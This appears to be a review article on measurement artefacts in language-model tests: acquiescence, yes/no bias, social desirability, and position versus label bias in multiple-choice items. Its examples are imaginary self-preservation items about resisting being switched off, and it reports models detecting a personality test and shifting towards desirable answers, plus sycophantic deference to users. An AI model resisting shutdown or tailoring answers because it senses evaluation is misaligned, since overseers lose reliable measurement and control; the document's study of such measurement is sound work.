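# Acquiescence, position bias and label bias in tests of language models

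## What is a response style, and how does it differ from an opinion or a goal?

Researchers often study language models with questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. The model rates how much it agrees with each statement, and the researchers combine its ratings into a score for a personality trait, a political leaning, willingness to take risks or a goal such as staying switched on. The score measures what it is supposed to measure only if the ratings depend on the content of the statements, but their form can also affect the ratings. A response style, which some papers call response bias, is a stable tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of a statement's content.

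Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a 50-item personality questionnaire. The models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. A person who is neither outgoing nor shy would instead rate both statements near the midpoint. Those three models are now old, but the problem persists. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found tendencies to agree or disagree regardless of a statement's content across a panel of 56 models.

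### Items, keying and recoding

An item is one question or statement in a test, and the trait is the value, goal or disposition that the test's makers want to measure. An imaginary test of self-preservation in AI systems might use a rating scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "I would try to stop anyone from switching me off" is a forward-keyed item, because agreeing counts for the trait. "I would let my operators switch me off" is reverse-keyed, because agreeing counts against it. Before adding up the answers, the testers recode those to reverse-keyed items by subtracting each from 6, so that a 1 becomes a 5 and a high score always means more self-preservation.

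A test's keying imbalance is the share of its items that are forward-keyed minus the share that are reverse-keyed. A test with equal numbers of each has balanced keying and an imbalance of 0. A test with fifteen forward-keyed items and five reverse-keyed items has an imbalance of +0.5, and an all-forward test has an imbalance of +1.

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says; an acquiescent model would agree with both statements about the off switch. Nay-saying is the opposite, and a nay-saying model would reject both. Meyer and colleagues write the difference between trait and style as an equation for a single answer:

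x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the response style and ε is random noise. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Because k multiplies only the trait, reversing an item reverses the effect of an opinion or a goal, but a response style still shifts the answer in the same direction. Four imaginary respondents illustrate how this affects the scores.

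| Respondent | "I would try to stop anyone from switching me off" | "I would let my operators switch me off" | Second answer after recoding | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong self-preservation, no response style | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Neutral on the trait, always agrees | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Neutral on the trait, always disagrees | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Picks whatever looks good | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

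With only the forward-keyed statement, the first two respondents would both score 5, and nothing in the data would tell them apart.

Models can show two other habits on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model must choose between "A. finish the task" and "B. obey the order to stop". Position bias is the tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, so the model might take the first option whether it says to finish or to stop. Label bias, also called token bias, is the tendency to choose an option because of the letter, number or word that marks it, so the model might take "A" even when "A" marks the last option. In the usual layout "A" also comes first, so testers cannot tell from a single answer which habit produced it. They can separate the two by counterbalancing, which means presenting the same item with its options in every order, or under every label, equally often. Many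 such questions are also forced choices, which leave the model no way to decline or to say that it is indifferent, so a habit gets recorded as a preference.

Meyer and colleagues apply the logic of reverse keying to choices between lotteries. The riskier lottery is option B in one problem and option A in another. A respondent who likes risk picks B and then A, whereas one who favours the later letter or the right-hand option picks B both times. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) had already set a related requirement for personality tests, called option-order symmetry, under which an answer should be treated as valid only if it stays the same when the options are reordered.

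Acquiescence, position bias and label bias are harder to tell apart on a rating scale, where "agree" is usually at the high-numbered, right-hand end. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, which concerns a questionnaire for Brazilian pupils, describes acquiescence as a preference for the upper or right-hand side of the scale. Meyer and colleagues' b also includes any lean towards one end of the scale or one labelled option, so a positive b does not necessarily indicate a preference for agreement itself.

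### How a model's answer becomes a score

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a digit. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can record the digit or letter the model writes as its answer, or they can record the probabilities of the permitted answers just before it writes.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) shows how to score a model from the probabilities of its possible answers. The researchers presented the items of a 44-item personality inventory one at a time, each with the full scale and an instruction to reply with a single digit. They took the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5, flipped them for reverse-keyed items and dropped the midpoint. The score was the log-odds of agreement against disagreement, log[(p4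 + p5) / (p1 + p2)]. If a model gives the five digits probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20, agreement is four times as probable as disagreement, and the score is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. This model's most probable written answer is "4", the same as that of a model that puts 0.95 on "4" and leans far more strongly towards agreement. Probabilities can reveal a slight habit that the written answer doesn't show, though the written answer is what a user sees.

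To learn whether two tests agree, researchers need many respondents, and they commonly count each model as one. If the models that score high on self-preservation also score high on power-seeking, the two tests correlate across models. Meyer and colleagues counted even the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as separate respondents, since they are separately trained systems. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, built a table of 50 models by 45 questionnaires and looked for what the questionnaires had in common. If models differ in how readily they agree, two all-forward tests, in which agreeing always raises the score, can correlate for that reason alone. Such a correlation is spurious because something other than the traits produced it.

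Researchers haven't settled whether a model is comparable to one person. Sühr and colleagues asked whether GPT-4 is an individual whose answers vary a little or a population from which each prompt draws a member. Much early work took the second view and put a persona before each item, such as an instruction to answer as an introvert. Personas create the variation that statistical analysis needs, and without them Sühr and colleagues found too little variation to analyse. But a correlation across personas describes how one model plays different roles, so studying how models differ requires correlations across models. Models from the same family share much of their training, so 56 of them probably provide less information than 56 unrelated people.

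Cronbach's alpha applies the idea of correlation inside a single test. It takes its name from the American psychologist Lee Cronbach, and it measures how far the items of a test rise and fall together across respondents. With k items whose average correlation with one another, after recoding, is r, the formula is:

α = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81, and thirty such items give 0.93, so a longer test looks more reliable even when its items are no more strongly correlated. Psychologists usually take a high alpha as a sign that the items measure one thing, but alpha doesn't show what that thing is, and it could be a habit of agreeing with items whatever they say. In Meyer and colleagues' panel, tests whose items were all or nearly all forward-keyed had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96. On tests with balanced keying, the average correlation fell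 to around zero, and on one behavioural task alpha was −0.52, which means that the recoded items tended to correlate negatively with each other.

### Noise, sycophancy and social desirability

Random noise has no lasting direction. A model that samples its answers may rate a statement 3 on one run and 4 on the next, and over many items these differences largely average out. This noise weakens correlations between tests. Plisiecki and colleagues left it in on purpose, so that any shared pattern they found would have to appear despite it. Meyer and colleagues instead turned off random sampling and found that a model's lean kept its direction and rough size, more so within one questionnaire than between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. The lean is too consistent to be noise, but it varies too much to be one fixed habit that acts equally everywhere.

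Sycophancy is agreement with the user's view. A sycophantic model tells a user who favours off switches that it would accept one, and tells a user who opposes them that it wouldn't. A bare questionnaire item doesn't include a user's view, but a model might treat the statement itself as somebody's view, and sycophancy would then look just like acquiescence. Meyer and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because training to please users should push models towards "agree", yet some of the models they tested lean towards "disagree". This is a good reason to reject sycophancy as the whole explanation, but sycophancy could still contribute in the models that lean towards "agree".

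Social desirability is the tendency to choose the answer that looks good, so it depends on the content of the item. The last respondent in the table rejects the statement about resisting and accepts the one about operators, as would an honest respondent with no wish to stay on. Reverse keying therefore does not remove social desirability, and in Meyer and colleagues' equation, θ includes it along with the trait.

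A tendency of this sort can still affect many tests at once. Plisiecki and colleagues found one component that accounted for 47.1% of the variation in their 45 questionnaire scores. To interpret it, they had three psychology interns rate the items without seeing any model's answers. Models high on the component tended to endorse statements about inner life and to avoid endorsing socially desirable ones. Together, the six properties that the interns rated explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were tied to the component, so most of it remains unexplained. The part that the ratings do explain depends on the items' content, so it is not a response style in the strict sense.

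### The dispute over response styles in people

Cronbach was writing about acquiescence in true-false exams by 1942. In the encyclopedia entry *Response Sets*, Samuel Messick gives Cronbach's 1946 definition of a response set as a habit or temporary disposition that makes people answer differently than they would if the same content were presented in another form. Douglas Jackson and Messick later proposed the name "response style" for response sets that last and reflect something about the person. Cronbach's definition includes social desirability, because people's answers change when they must choose between two equally flattering statements. Messick also counts it as a response set, though he grants that it is not independent of content.

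Acquiescence became notorious through the F-scale, a test that Theodor Adorno and colleagues published in 1947 to measure authoritarian leanings (the F stands for fascist). Agreeing with any item counted as authoritarian. Scores correlated with scores for ethnocentrism, rigidity, dogmatism, suggestibility and other traits, which together seemed to describe a personality type. *The Measurement of Authoritarian Attitudes*, a report from the Educational Testing Service, warned that acquiescence might explain these correlations better than the content of the items did. Jackson then wrote a version in which each item had the opposite meaning and gave both versions to the same people. If they had answered based on content, the correlation between the two versions should have been negative, but he found a high positive correlation.

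Some psychologists then began to study acquiescence in its own right. In 1960 Arthur Couch and Kenneth Keniston reported that "yeasayers" tended to be extraverted, expressive and impulsive. Others attributed much of the variation on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-false questionnaire used in clinics, to acquiescence and social desirability.

Leonard Rorer argued in 1965 that response styles were a myth. If people really differed in a general readiness to agree, different measures of that readiness should correlate, but often they barely did. *Acquiescent Response Tendency* (2005), a repost of an older article by the psychologist John Ray, answers that the correlations from a test worded in one direction always have at least two interpretations, and that a careful researcher rules one of them out. Rorer and Ray can both be right, because Rorer's point is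 evidence against acquiescence as a broad personality trait but doesn't justify wording every item in the same direction. Some data also supported Ray's side. When researchers added up the raw answers on balanced scales without recoding them, the totals were reliable enough to suggest a real tendency to agree.

Later evidence has mostly gone against the strong form of Rorer's claim. Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert, in *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, gave the same people two questionnaires a year apart, with separate random sets of items, and found a substantial stable component in their response styles. Henninger and Plieninger (2020) describe such styles as ubiquitous in rating data and consistent across traits. Meyer and colleagues attribute 9 to 16% of the differences between 20,993 people on a nearly balanced personality inventory to response style, which is enough to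 distort a test scored in only one direction but far too little to make personality scores meaningless. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* had earlier found a major effect on authoritarianism scales, with their ambiguous items and one-way scoring, but no effect of similar importance on the MMPI.

Uncertainty seems to matter most in producing a response style. In *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, Messick (1966) writes that psychologists first saw acquiescence as agreement with items that people don't know how to answer. Language models are given many such items. Meyer and colleagues cite "I like to go to parties", which presupposes a body and a social life. If the older account also applies to models, the form of such a statement should affect their answers more than its content does.

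## Do language models agree with statements regardless of what they say?

Some models do, others tend to reject statements regardless of content, and the direction can change with the form of the question. Experiments on models from 2023 mostly found a tendency to agree. A larger experiment in 2025 found a preference for the word "no", and studies of models from 2026 have found leanings in both directions. These findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different biases under similar names.

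### Agreement on rating scales and in surveys

Sühr and colleagues turned the contradictory answers in their 2023 experiment into a number, which they call agree bias:

agree bias = (average score on forward-keyed items) − (average recoded score on reverse-keyed items)

Suppose a model rates two statements about being outgoing 4 and 4, and two statements about being shy 4 and 3. Recoding turns the last two ratings into 2 and 3. The forward-keyed average is 4 and the recoded average is 2.5, so the agree bias, which is the difference between them, is 1.5. A respondent who went by content alone would score about 0, and one who always chose "strongly agree" would score 5 − 1 = 4. Agree bias is twice the response style b in Meyer and colleagues' equation, because the style raises the first average by b and lowers the second by b. An agree bias of 1.5 therefore means the model's ratings are about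 three quarters of a point too high on the five-point scale.

On the 50 personality statements, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both had an agree bias of about 1.5, and GPT-4 had one of 0.6. Sühr and colleagues compared the models with 1,015,342 people who had taken the same questionnaire online and whose average bias was close to zero. Scores as high as those of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were very rare among these people (p < 0.005). GPT-4's score was higher than 89% of theirs, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

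Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, used opinion polls instead. They took 176 two-option questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and reworded each to suggest the first option. For example, they replaced a question about whether the United States had become more united or more divided since the pandemic began with one that used the words "Wouldn't you agree" to suggest it was more united. The options became "yes" and "no". Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation answered each version 50 times. After the rewording, six chose the suggested option significantly more often, one chose it significantly less often, and two showed no significant change. The largest rise was 18.5 percentage points, in Solar, a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 further trained to follow instructions.

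This work concluded overall that models lack human response biases, and later papers often cite it for that. The conclusion rested on five tests, only one of which was about acquiescence. The others looked at the effects of changing the order of the options, using "forbid" or "not allow" in the question, adding a "don't know" option, and including a middle option. No model matched the human pattern on all five.

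The researchers also added typos to the questions as a control, since people's answers don't change when a few letters are out of place. Scrambling the letters inside words moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by 28.7 points, so the 5.5-point shift from the suggestive wording is weak evidence of acquiescence. The evidence is stronger for Solar and for the base and chat versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The suggestive wording produced the largest rises in these three models, and none of the typos changed their answers significantly.

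Social desirability can also produce agreement. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models of its time a 100-item personality questionnaire and varied how many items the model saw at once. When GPT-4 saw twenty items instead of one, its scores rose on the four traits that people value, such as conscientiousness, and fell on neuroticism. The average shift was 0.82 points on the five-point scale, or 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. The researchers suggest that a model can detect that it is taking a personality test when it sees several items together. Given five random items, GPT-4 could identify their source with over 90% accuracy.

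They then repeated the test with every item keyed in the same direction. The shift was 0.76 points when all the items were forward-keyed and 0.37 points when all were reverse-keyed. If growing agreement had been the only cause, the second shift would have been as large as the first but in the opposite direction. If the effects of desirability and keying add together, desirability accounts for about 0.57 points and keying for about 0.2. This split is rough because the negations in the reversed items could also have weakened the effect. Still, most of the shift in GPT-4's scores seems to have come from the items' content.

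### Saying "no" and disagreeing

In 2025 the evidence seemed to reverse. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported that models other than GPT-4o tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, so the phrasing of the question changed their decision even when the action stayed the same. People did not show this tendency.

A model that answers "no" has not necessarily disagreed with anything. Asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", a model that says "no" accepts that the clause is valid. Two differently worded questions about the same clause can separate the habits:

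| Habit | "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" | "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the statement whatever it says | Yes | No |
| Rejects the statement whatever it says | No | Yes |
| Prefers the word "yes" | Yes | Yes |
| Prefers the word "no" | No | No |

A model that judges the clause valid gives the answers in the first row, so researchers also need many invalid clauses.

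Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, ran such a test on nine classification tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. The tasks included deciding whether a contract clause restricts competition and whether a sentence defines a term. Braun put each of 7,595 questions to five models in five phrasings:

- Neutral: "What kind of clause is this?", with "valid" and "void" as the answers
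- Yes/no: "Is this clause valid?"
- Agreement: "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Negated agreement: "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Disagreement: "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

An acquiescent model should choose "valid" more often when the question asks it to agree than when the question is neutral. In English, all five models chose it less often. The table gives the number of each kind of answer to the roughly 3,400 English questions.

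| Model | Neutral, first option | Neutral, second option | "No" to yes/no | "No" to agreement | "No" to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,915 | 479 | 1,391 | 1,115 | 1,390 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,704 | 690 | 2,088 | 1,978 | 734 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,985 | 409 | 996 | 837 | 1,605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,768 | 1,626 | 2,131 | 2,105 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,977 | 1,476 |

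GPT-4o, for instance, chose the second option 1,265 times when the question was neutral but answered "no" 1,977 times when asked whether it agreed. When the models were asked whether they disagreed, "no" meant accepting the statement, so a model biased towards disagreeing would answer "no" less often than it had chosen the second option under the neutral wording. But four of the five models answered "no" more often, and Gemma 2's count rose from 409 to 1,605. Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

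The counts are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear. The first option was correct for about half of the English questions, but the models chose it between 52% and 88% of the time when the question was neutral. Some of the rise in "no" may therefore come from the models losing a preference for the first option. On the plain yes/no questions, Mistral Small, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o said "no" 62 to 63% of the time, which was more often than was correct. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 said "yes" too often, 59% and 71% of the time.

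A consistent model would answer "no" when asked whether it disagrees as often as it answers "yes" when asked whether it agrees, since both answers accept the statement. Llama 3.1 said "yes" 2,279 times when asked whether it agreed, but "no" only 1,390 times when asked whether it disagreed. GPT-4o was the only model to say "no" to the disagreement wording more often (1,476 times) than "yes" to the agreement wording (1,417 times). The other four models said "yes" more often than "no" across the two wordings combined.

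The "yes" and "no" labels may also be reversed for the disagreement wording. Braun lists 3,125 "yes" answers from Llama 3.3 to that wording, but under the paper's own scoring rule they would be "no" answers. If the scoring rule is right and the labels are reversed, three of the models lean towards "no" over the two wordings and two lean towards "yes". Either way, the five models do not share a preference for "no".

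Even Braun found no clear pattern in German and Polish. When the German question asked for agreement, "no" became more common in two models and less common in three. Each of these languages had only one task, and only 37 of the 755 German clauses were void, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the language from that of the task. Braun also notes that all the texts were legal and that each condition had only one prompt.

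### Evidence from models of 2026

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the possible habits in a much larger experiment, with 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. For each of twenty moral dilemmas, Huang asked the models in separate conversations whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it.

Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time to both questions. Its answers imply 30% support for the action on the first question and 70% on the second. The difference, 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, measures the bias towards "no", and the average, 50%, estimates the model's support for the action with that bias removed. The measure runs from −1, for a model that always says "no", to +1, for one that always says "yes".

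This difference still mixes several habits. Huang printed "yes" first in half of the trials and "no" first in the other half, to separate the effect of the word from that of its position. In further trials, Huang replaced the words with the letters A and B, and each letter stood for each answer equally often. Any remaining preference for the affirmative answer, which Huang calls verdict attachment, can't come from a word, a letter or a position in the list. Of the habits in the experiment, it is the closest to acquiescence, because a model that has it tends to affirm both that it approves of something and that it opposes it.

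Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its extended reasoning turned off, had the largest overall pull, at −0.91. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21. Verdict attachment was close to zero, so the model tended to say "no" without tending to reject what the question proposed. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had an overall pull of only −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary check with reversed questions, but its verdict attachment was +0.42, the highest in the experiment. If the effects are additive, a tendency to avoid the word "yes" nearly cancelled out Luna's tendency to affirm.

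Reasoning before answering helped, but unevenly. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall pull 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's overall pull hardly changed, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Huang also found that the pull almost disappeared on dilemmas where a model had a strong preference and was largest where it had almost none. This fits the older account that people acquiesce when they are uncertain.

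Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so it also helps to test models on questions that do. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tests 29 models with simple questions about words such as "might" and "probably". For instance, if someone might come to a party, it doesn't follow that they probably will. The paper measures bias as accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" minus accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no". A model scores +1 if it always says "yes" and −1 if it always says "no".

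Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". Small models had the most extreme scores, with Qwen3 0.6B at +0.84 and the smallest Gemma 4 at −0.66. Larger commercial models leaned less, also in different directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 −0.25 and GPT-5.4-mini −0.34. On the easiest type of question, 28 of the 29 models leaned towards "yes", but on the two hardest types they split about evenly. Hasan and colleagues infer that a model's bias mostly determines its answers to the hard questions. They turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so their figures probably overstate the bias of models that reason before they answer.

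### Which explanation fits which result?

A preference for the word "no" fits the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 very well, and it also fits the results of Cheung and colleagues. It cannot explain why some models over-use "yes". It also doesn't apply to the personality questionnaires, where the models rated their agreement on a five-point scale instead of choosing between "yes" and "no".

That difference in format might explain why the early and later results differ. GPT-4 leaned towards agreement on a rating scale, while its successor GPT-4o said "no" too often to yes/no questions about contracts, but these are different models and different questions. Huang's comparison is better because the same models also rated the same dilemmas on numerical scales. The typical spread between differently worded rating questions was only 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1, whereas the yes/no format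 produced pulls as large as 0.91. The yes/no format therefore seems to add its own bias. But rating scales don't push every model towards agreement, since Meyer and colleagues found leanings in both directions.

Training to please users may also cause acquiescence. Companies train chat models partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, and people may prefer answers that agree with them. Tjuatja and colleagues compared the Llama 2 chat models with base models that had not had this training, and report that the training generally made models less sensitive to suggestive wording. On the acquiescence questions, the two smaller chat models were less sensitive than their base models, but the largest shifted by 11.1 points towards the suggested option, compared with 7.3 for its base model.

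Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, has much more recent evidence, from 106 models. Parikh asked each model to confirm everyday choices, such as a name for a cat, using either a neutral question, "Is Luna the better choice?", or a leading one, "Luna is the better choice, right?". Parikh asked about both options of every choice, which cancels out a model's own taste and any constant preference for "yes" or "no". The leading version raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol. Among the Claude models, the effect went from a 7-point rise in Claude 3 Haiku to a 39-point fall in Claude Sonnet 5.5.

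Most of the increases in agreement in the oldest models were too small to be statistically significant, and much of these models' extra agreement disappeared when letters replaced "yes" and "no". The decrease in the newer models remained. The pattern also depends on the neutral question. When the question was "Should I go with Luna?", adding "right?" lowered agreement in both old and new models.

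The newer models still defer to users. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh also tested four families of open models at different stages of training. In every family, the training that follows the initial training on text increased agreement with a view the user had stated. Training to please therefore explains a good deal about conversations in which the user reveals an opinion, but less about bare questionnaire items or a preference for "no". Fine-tuning might still produce that preference in some other way. According to 404 Media, a news site that covered the study of moral dilemmas, the researchers suspect that companies introduce the bias when they train models to behave as a good chatbot should.

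The last explanation is that models misread negation. A model that overlooks the "not" in a reversed item will agree with both the original statement and its opposite, and so look acquiescent. In Hasan and colleagues' experiment, replacing "incorrect" with "not correct" in the question cut Opus 4.7's accuracy from 78% to 21% and raised its share of "yes" answers from 10% to 66%. The cause may be ambiguity rather than faulty logic. People often use "Is it not correct that...?" to ask for confirmation, and a model that reads it that way will say "yes" when it thinks the statement is correct. Braun objected to the wording of the earlier survey experiment because "Wouldn't you agree...?" has the same ambiguity.

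Braun's results might contain real misreadings too. On one task about confidentiality agreements, Llama 3.3's accuracy fell from 89% under the neutral wording to 9% under the disagreement wording. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have distinguished the two kinds of clause. It may have read "disagree" as "agree" and so given the wrong answers. But if the labels in the main table are correct, the model's answers were right and the scoring was reversed.

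Overlooked negations cannot explain most of the evidence. Hasan and colleagues found almost the same ranking of models when they used only questions without negation (a correlation of 0.90), and the most biased models still did worst. Meyer and colleagues took a 300-item personality questionnaire, dropped every reverse-keyed item that contained a negation, and recalculated the correlations between the forward-keyed and remaining reverse-keyed items. None of the five correlations changed by more than 0.08, so the models were also giving contradictory answers to pairs without negation, such as "outgoing" and "shy".

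## Do models choose an option for its position or for its letter?

Some models choose mostly by letter and others mostly by position, and the balance can shift when the labels change. An ordinary multiple-choice test can't separate the two biases, because moving an option from A to D changes both its letter and its position.

*PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about scientific papers. Over 50 four-option questions, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. These counts fit a preference for the letter "D" and a preference for the last option equally well. The developers then asked each question in three orders, moving the option texts but keeping the letters in place, and took a majority vote. Accuracy on a separate set of questions rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, though only two answers changed. Voting of this kind can correct for a preference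 without showing whether it is for the letter or the position. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answers to exam questions for Chilean teachers through all four positions. Some models avoided D, but the researchers note that their design can't separate the effect of the letter from that of the position either.

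To separate a preference for a position from a preference for a letter, testers have to print the letters out of order. The table shows the choices of two imaginary models, one that always takes the first option and one that always takes "A".

| What the model sees | Always takes the first option | Always takes "A" |
|---|---|---|
| A. finish the task; B. obey the order to stop | finish | finish |
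| A. obey the order to stop; B. finish the task | stop | stop |
| B. finish the task; A. obey the order to stop | finish | stop |
| B. obey the order to stop; A. finish the task | stop | finish |

The models give the same answers in the first two layouts and different answers in the last two. The drawback is that lists starting with "B" look odd, and a model may do worse on them for that reason alone.

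### Shuffling and removing the letters

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks. They first moved every correct answer to the same slot. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, the 30-billion-parameter Llama scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with all the correct answers at A and 41.2% with them all at D.

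They measured the lean by the standard deviation of a model's recalls, which can be called the recall spread. A model's recall for A is the share of questions it gets right when A is the correct answer. If its recalls for the four letters are 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, the recall spread is 11.2 points. If all four are equal, it is 0. The recall spread doesn't depend on how often each letter is correct, whereas a simple count of the model's answers does.

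Zheng and colleagues then repeated the test with the letters shuffled, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and again with no letters. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Labels | Recall spread, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Recall spread, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
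| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

After the letters are shuffled, each one appears in every position, so a preference for a position can no longer raise one letter's recall above another's. Shuffling barely changed the spread in recall between letters, which suggests that the letters themselves had caused it. Removing the letters nearly eliminated the spread. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias is the main cause and that position bias is weaker and less regular.

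But removing the letters also changed how the models answered. GPT-3.5 had to write out its chosen option, and for the open models the researchers compared the probabilities of the options' full texts. This change could explain some of the fall in the spread. Without the letters, the lean almost disappeared in the 13-billion-parameter Llama but stayed pronounced in the 30-billion one, and it rose slightly in two versions of Llama 2 on MMLU and ARC. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a preference for a letter and a preference for a position may have partly cancelled each other out in those two models.

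Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the shuffling test on 11 models. If letters alone caused the bias, shuffling should leave the recall spread about the same. In four models it changed by less than 0.7 points, but it rose from 8.5 to 23.7 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and fell from 11.0 to 1.9 in the 70-billion chat version. Alzahrani and colleagues call the test inconclusive, and the mixed results support that judgement. The large fall would be expected if the chat model had been choosing by position. The rise in the small model is harder to interpret. Its accuracy dropped to 32%, not far above guessing, so the unusual format may have confused it and strengthened its bias towards a particular letter.

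Alzahrani and colleagues next replaced A, B, C and D with rare symbols that have no natural order (œ, §, a Cyrillic letter and ü). The lean grew in ten of the 11 models and stayed the same in one, though it should have shrunk if it came only from the familiarity of "A" or "B". In phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the recall spread rose from 4.0 to 39.1. On three subjects they also shuffled these symbols among the options, which lowered the spread in nine models but still left it between 8 and 29 points across the 11. They conclude that models always lean towards some of the symbols, whichever symbols are used. They could not work out how much of the lean came from the symbols and how much from the options' positions.

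Another of their tests, which supports Zheng and colleagues, kept the usual letters in the usual order but scored each model by the probability of an option's text instead of its letter. The recall spread fell in nine of the 11 models, and in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model it fell from 16.1 to 3.5. Because the options stayed in the same positions, much of the bias probably arises when a model has to answer with a letter. Accuracy also fell, by 4 to 17 points.

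In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) did something similar with 13 newer open models. They put the same dash in front of every option and had the model write out its choice. On standard benchmarks, this cut the variance in accuracy between different option orders to about a third.

The researchers also wrote 1,000 questions out of random words, on which models could only guess and should score about 25%. Each prompt began with five solved examples, and when the researchers moved the "correct" answers of the test questions to one slot, they moved those of the examples there too. With ordinary letters, some models scored above 95%, and a few of these explicitly mentioned the examples in their reasoning. Replacing the letters with dashes and having models answer in full text lowered every model's median accuracy, by 12.5 to 52 points. An apparent preference for "C" can therefore come from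 examples in which C was always right, and testers can avoid this by leaving out the examples or varying which option is correct in them.

### Reversing the letters or the order

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Zheng and colleagues. They asked six models each question twice and counted how often the content of the answer changed. The second time, they reversed either the letters, leaving the options in place, or the order of the options, letting each keep its letter. In 17 of 18 comparisons, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 changed their answers more often when the order was reversed than when the letters were. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 changed 24% of its answers when the letters were reversed and 31% when the order was.

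The results for Llama 2 were mixed. The clearest came from Winogrande, a benchmark in which the model picks which of two options completes a sentence. The three chat models scored between 44% and 49%, slightly worse than guessing. The table shows how often their answers changed.

| Llama 2 chat model | Letters reversed | Order reversed | Texts swapped under fixed letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4% | 97% | 100% |
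| 13 billion | 89% | 4% | 100% |
| 70 billion | 96% | 20% | 100% |

Changing the letters hardly affected the smallest model's choices, while changing the order nearly always did, so it chose almost entirely by position. The two larger models chose mainly by letter. The last column shows the usual check, which keeps the letters in order and moves the option texts, and its result is the same for all three models. The models differ even though they belong to the same family and had largely the same training, so one can't assume that the next version of a model will have the same habit.

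GPT-3.5 appears to follow letters in one paper and order in the other. The two groups used different versions of the model, but they also measured different things. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows how the measures relate. When every option appears equally often in every slot, the overall spread in how often a model picks each letter equals the share of questions on which its answer changes with the order, multiplied by the spread of its letter choices on those questions.

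Suppose a model's answer changes on 20% of questions, and on those it picks A, B, C and D 45%, 25%, 20% and 10% of the time. On the other 80% it follows the content, so it picks each letter equally often. Over all questions the shares are 29%, 25%, 24% and 22%. The preference for A looks mild even though the layout affects one answer in five. Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, while Zheng and colleagues measured only the preference that remained after changes in different directions cancelled out. A model could be very sensitive to order without consistently favouring any position.

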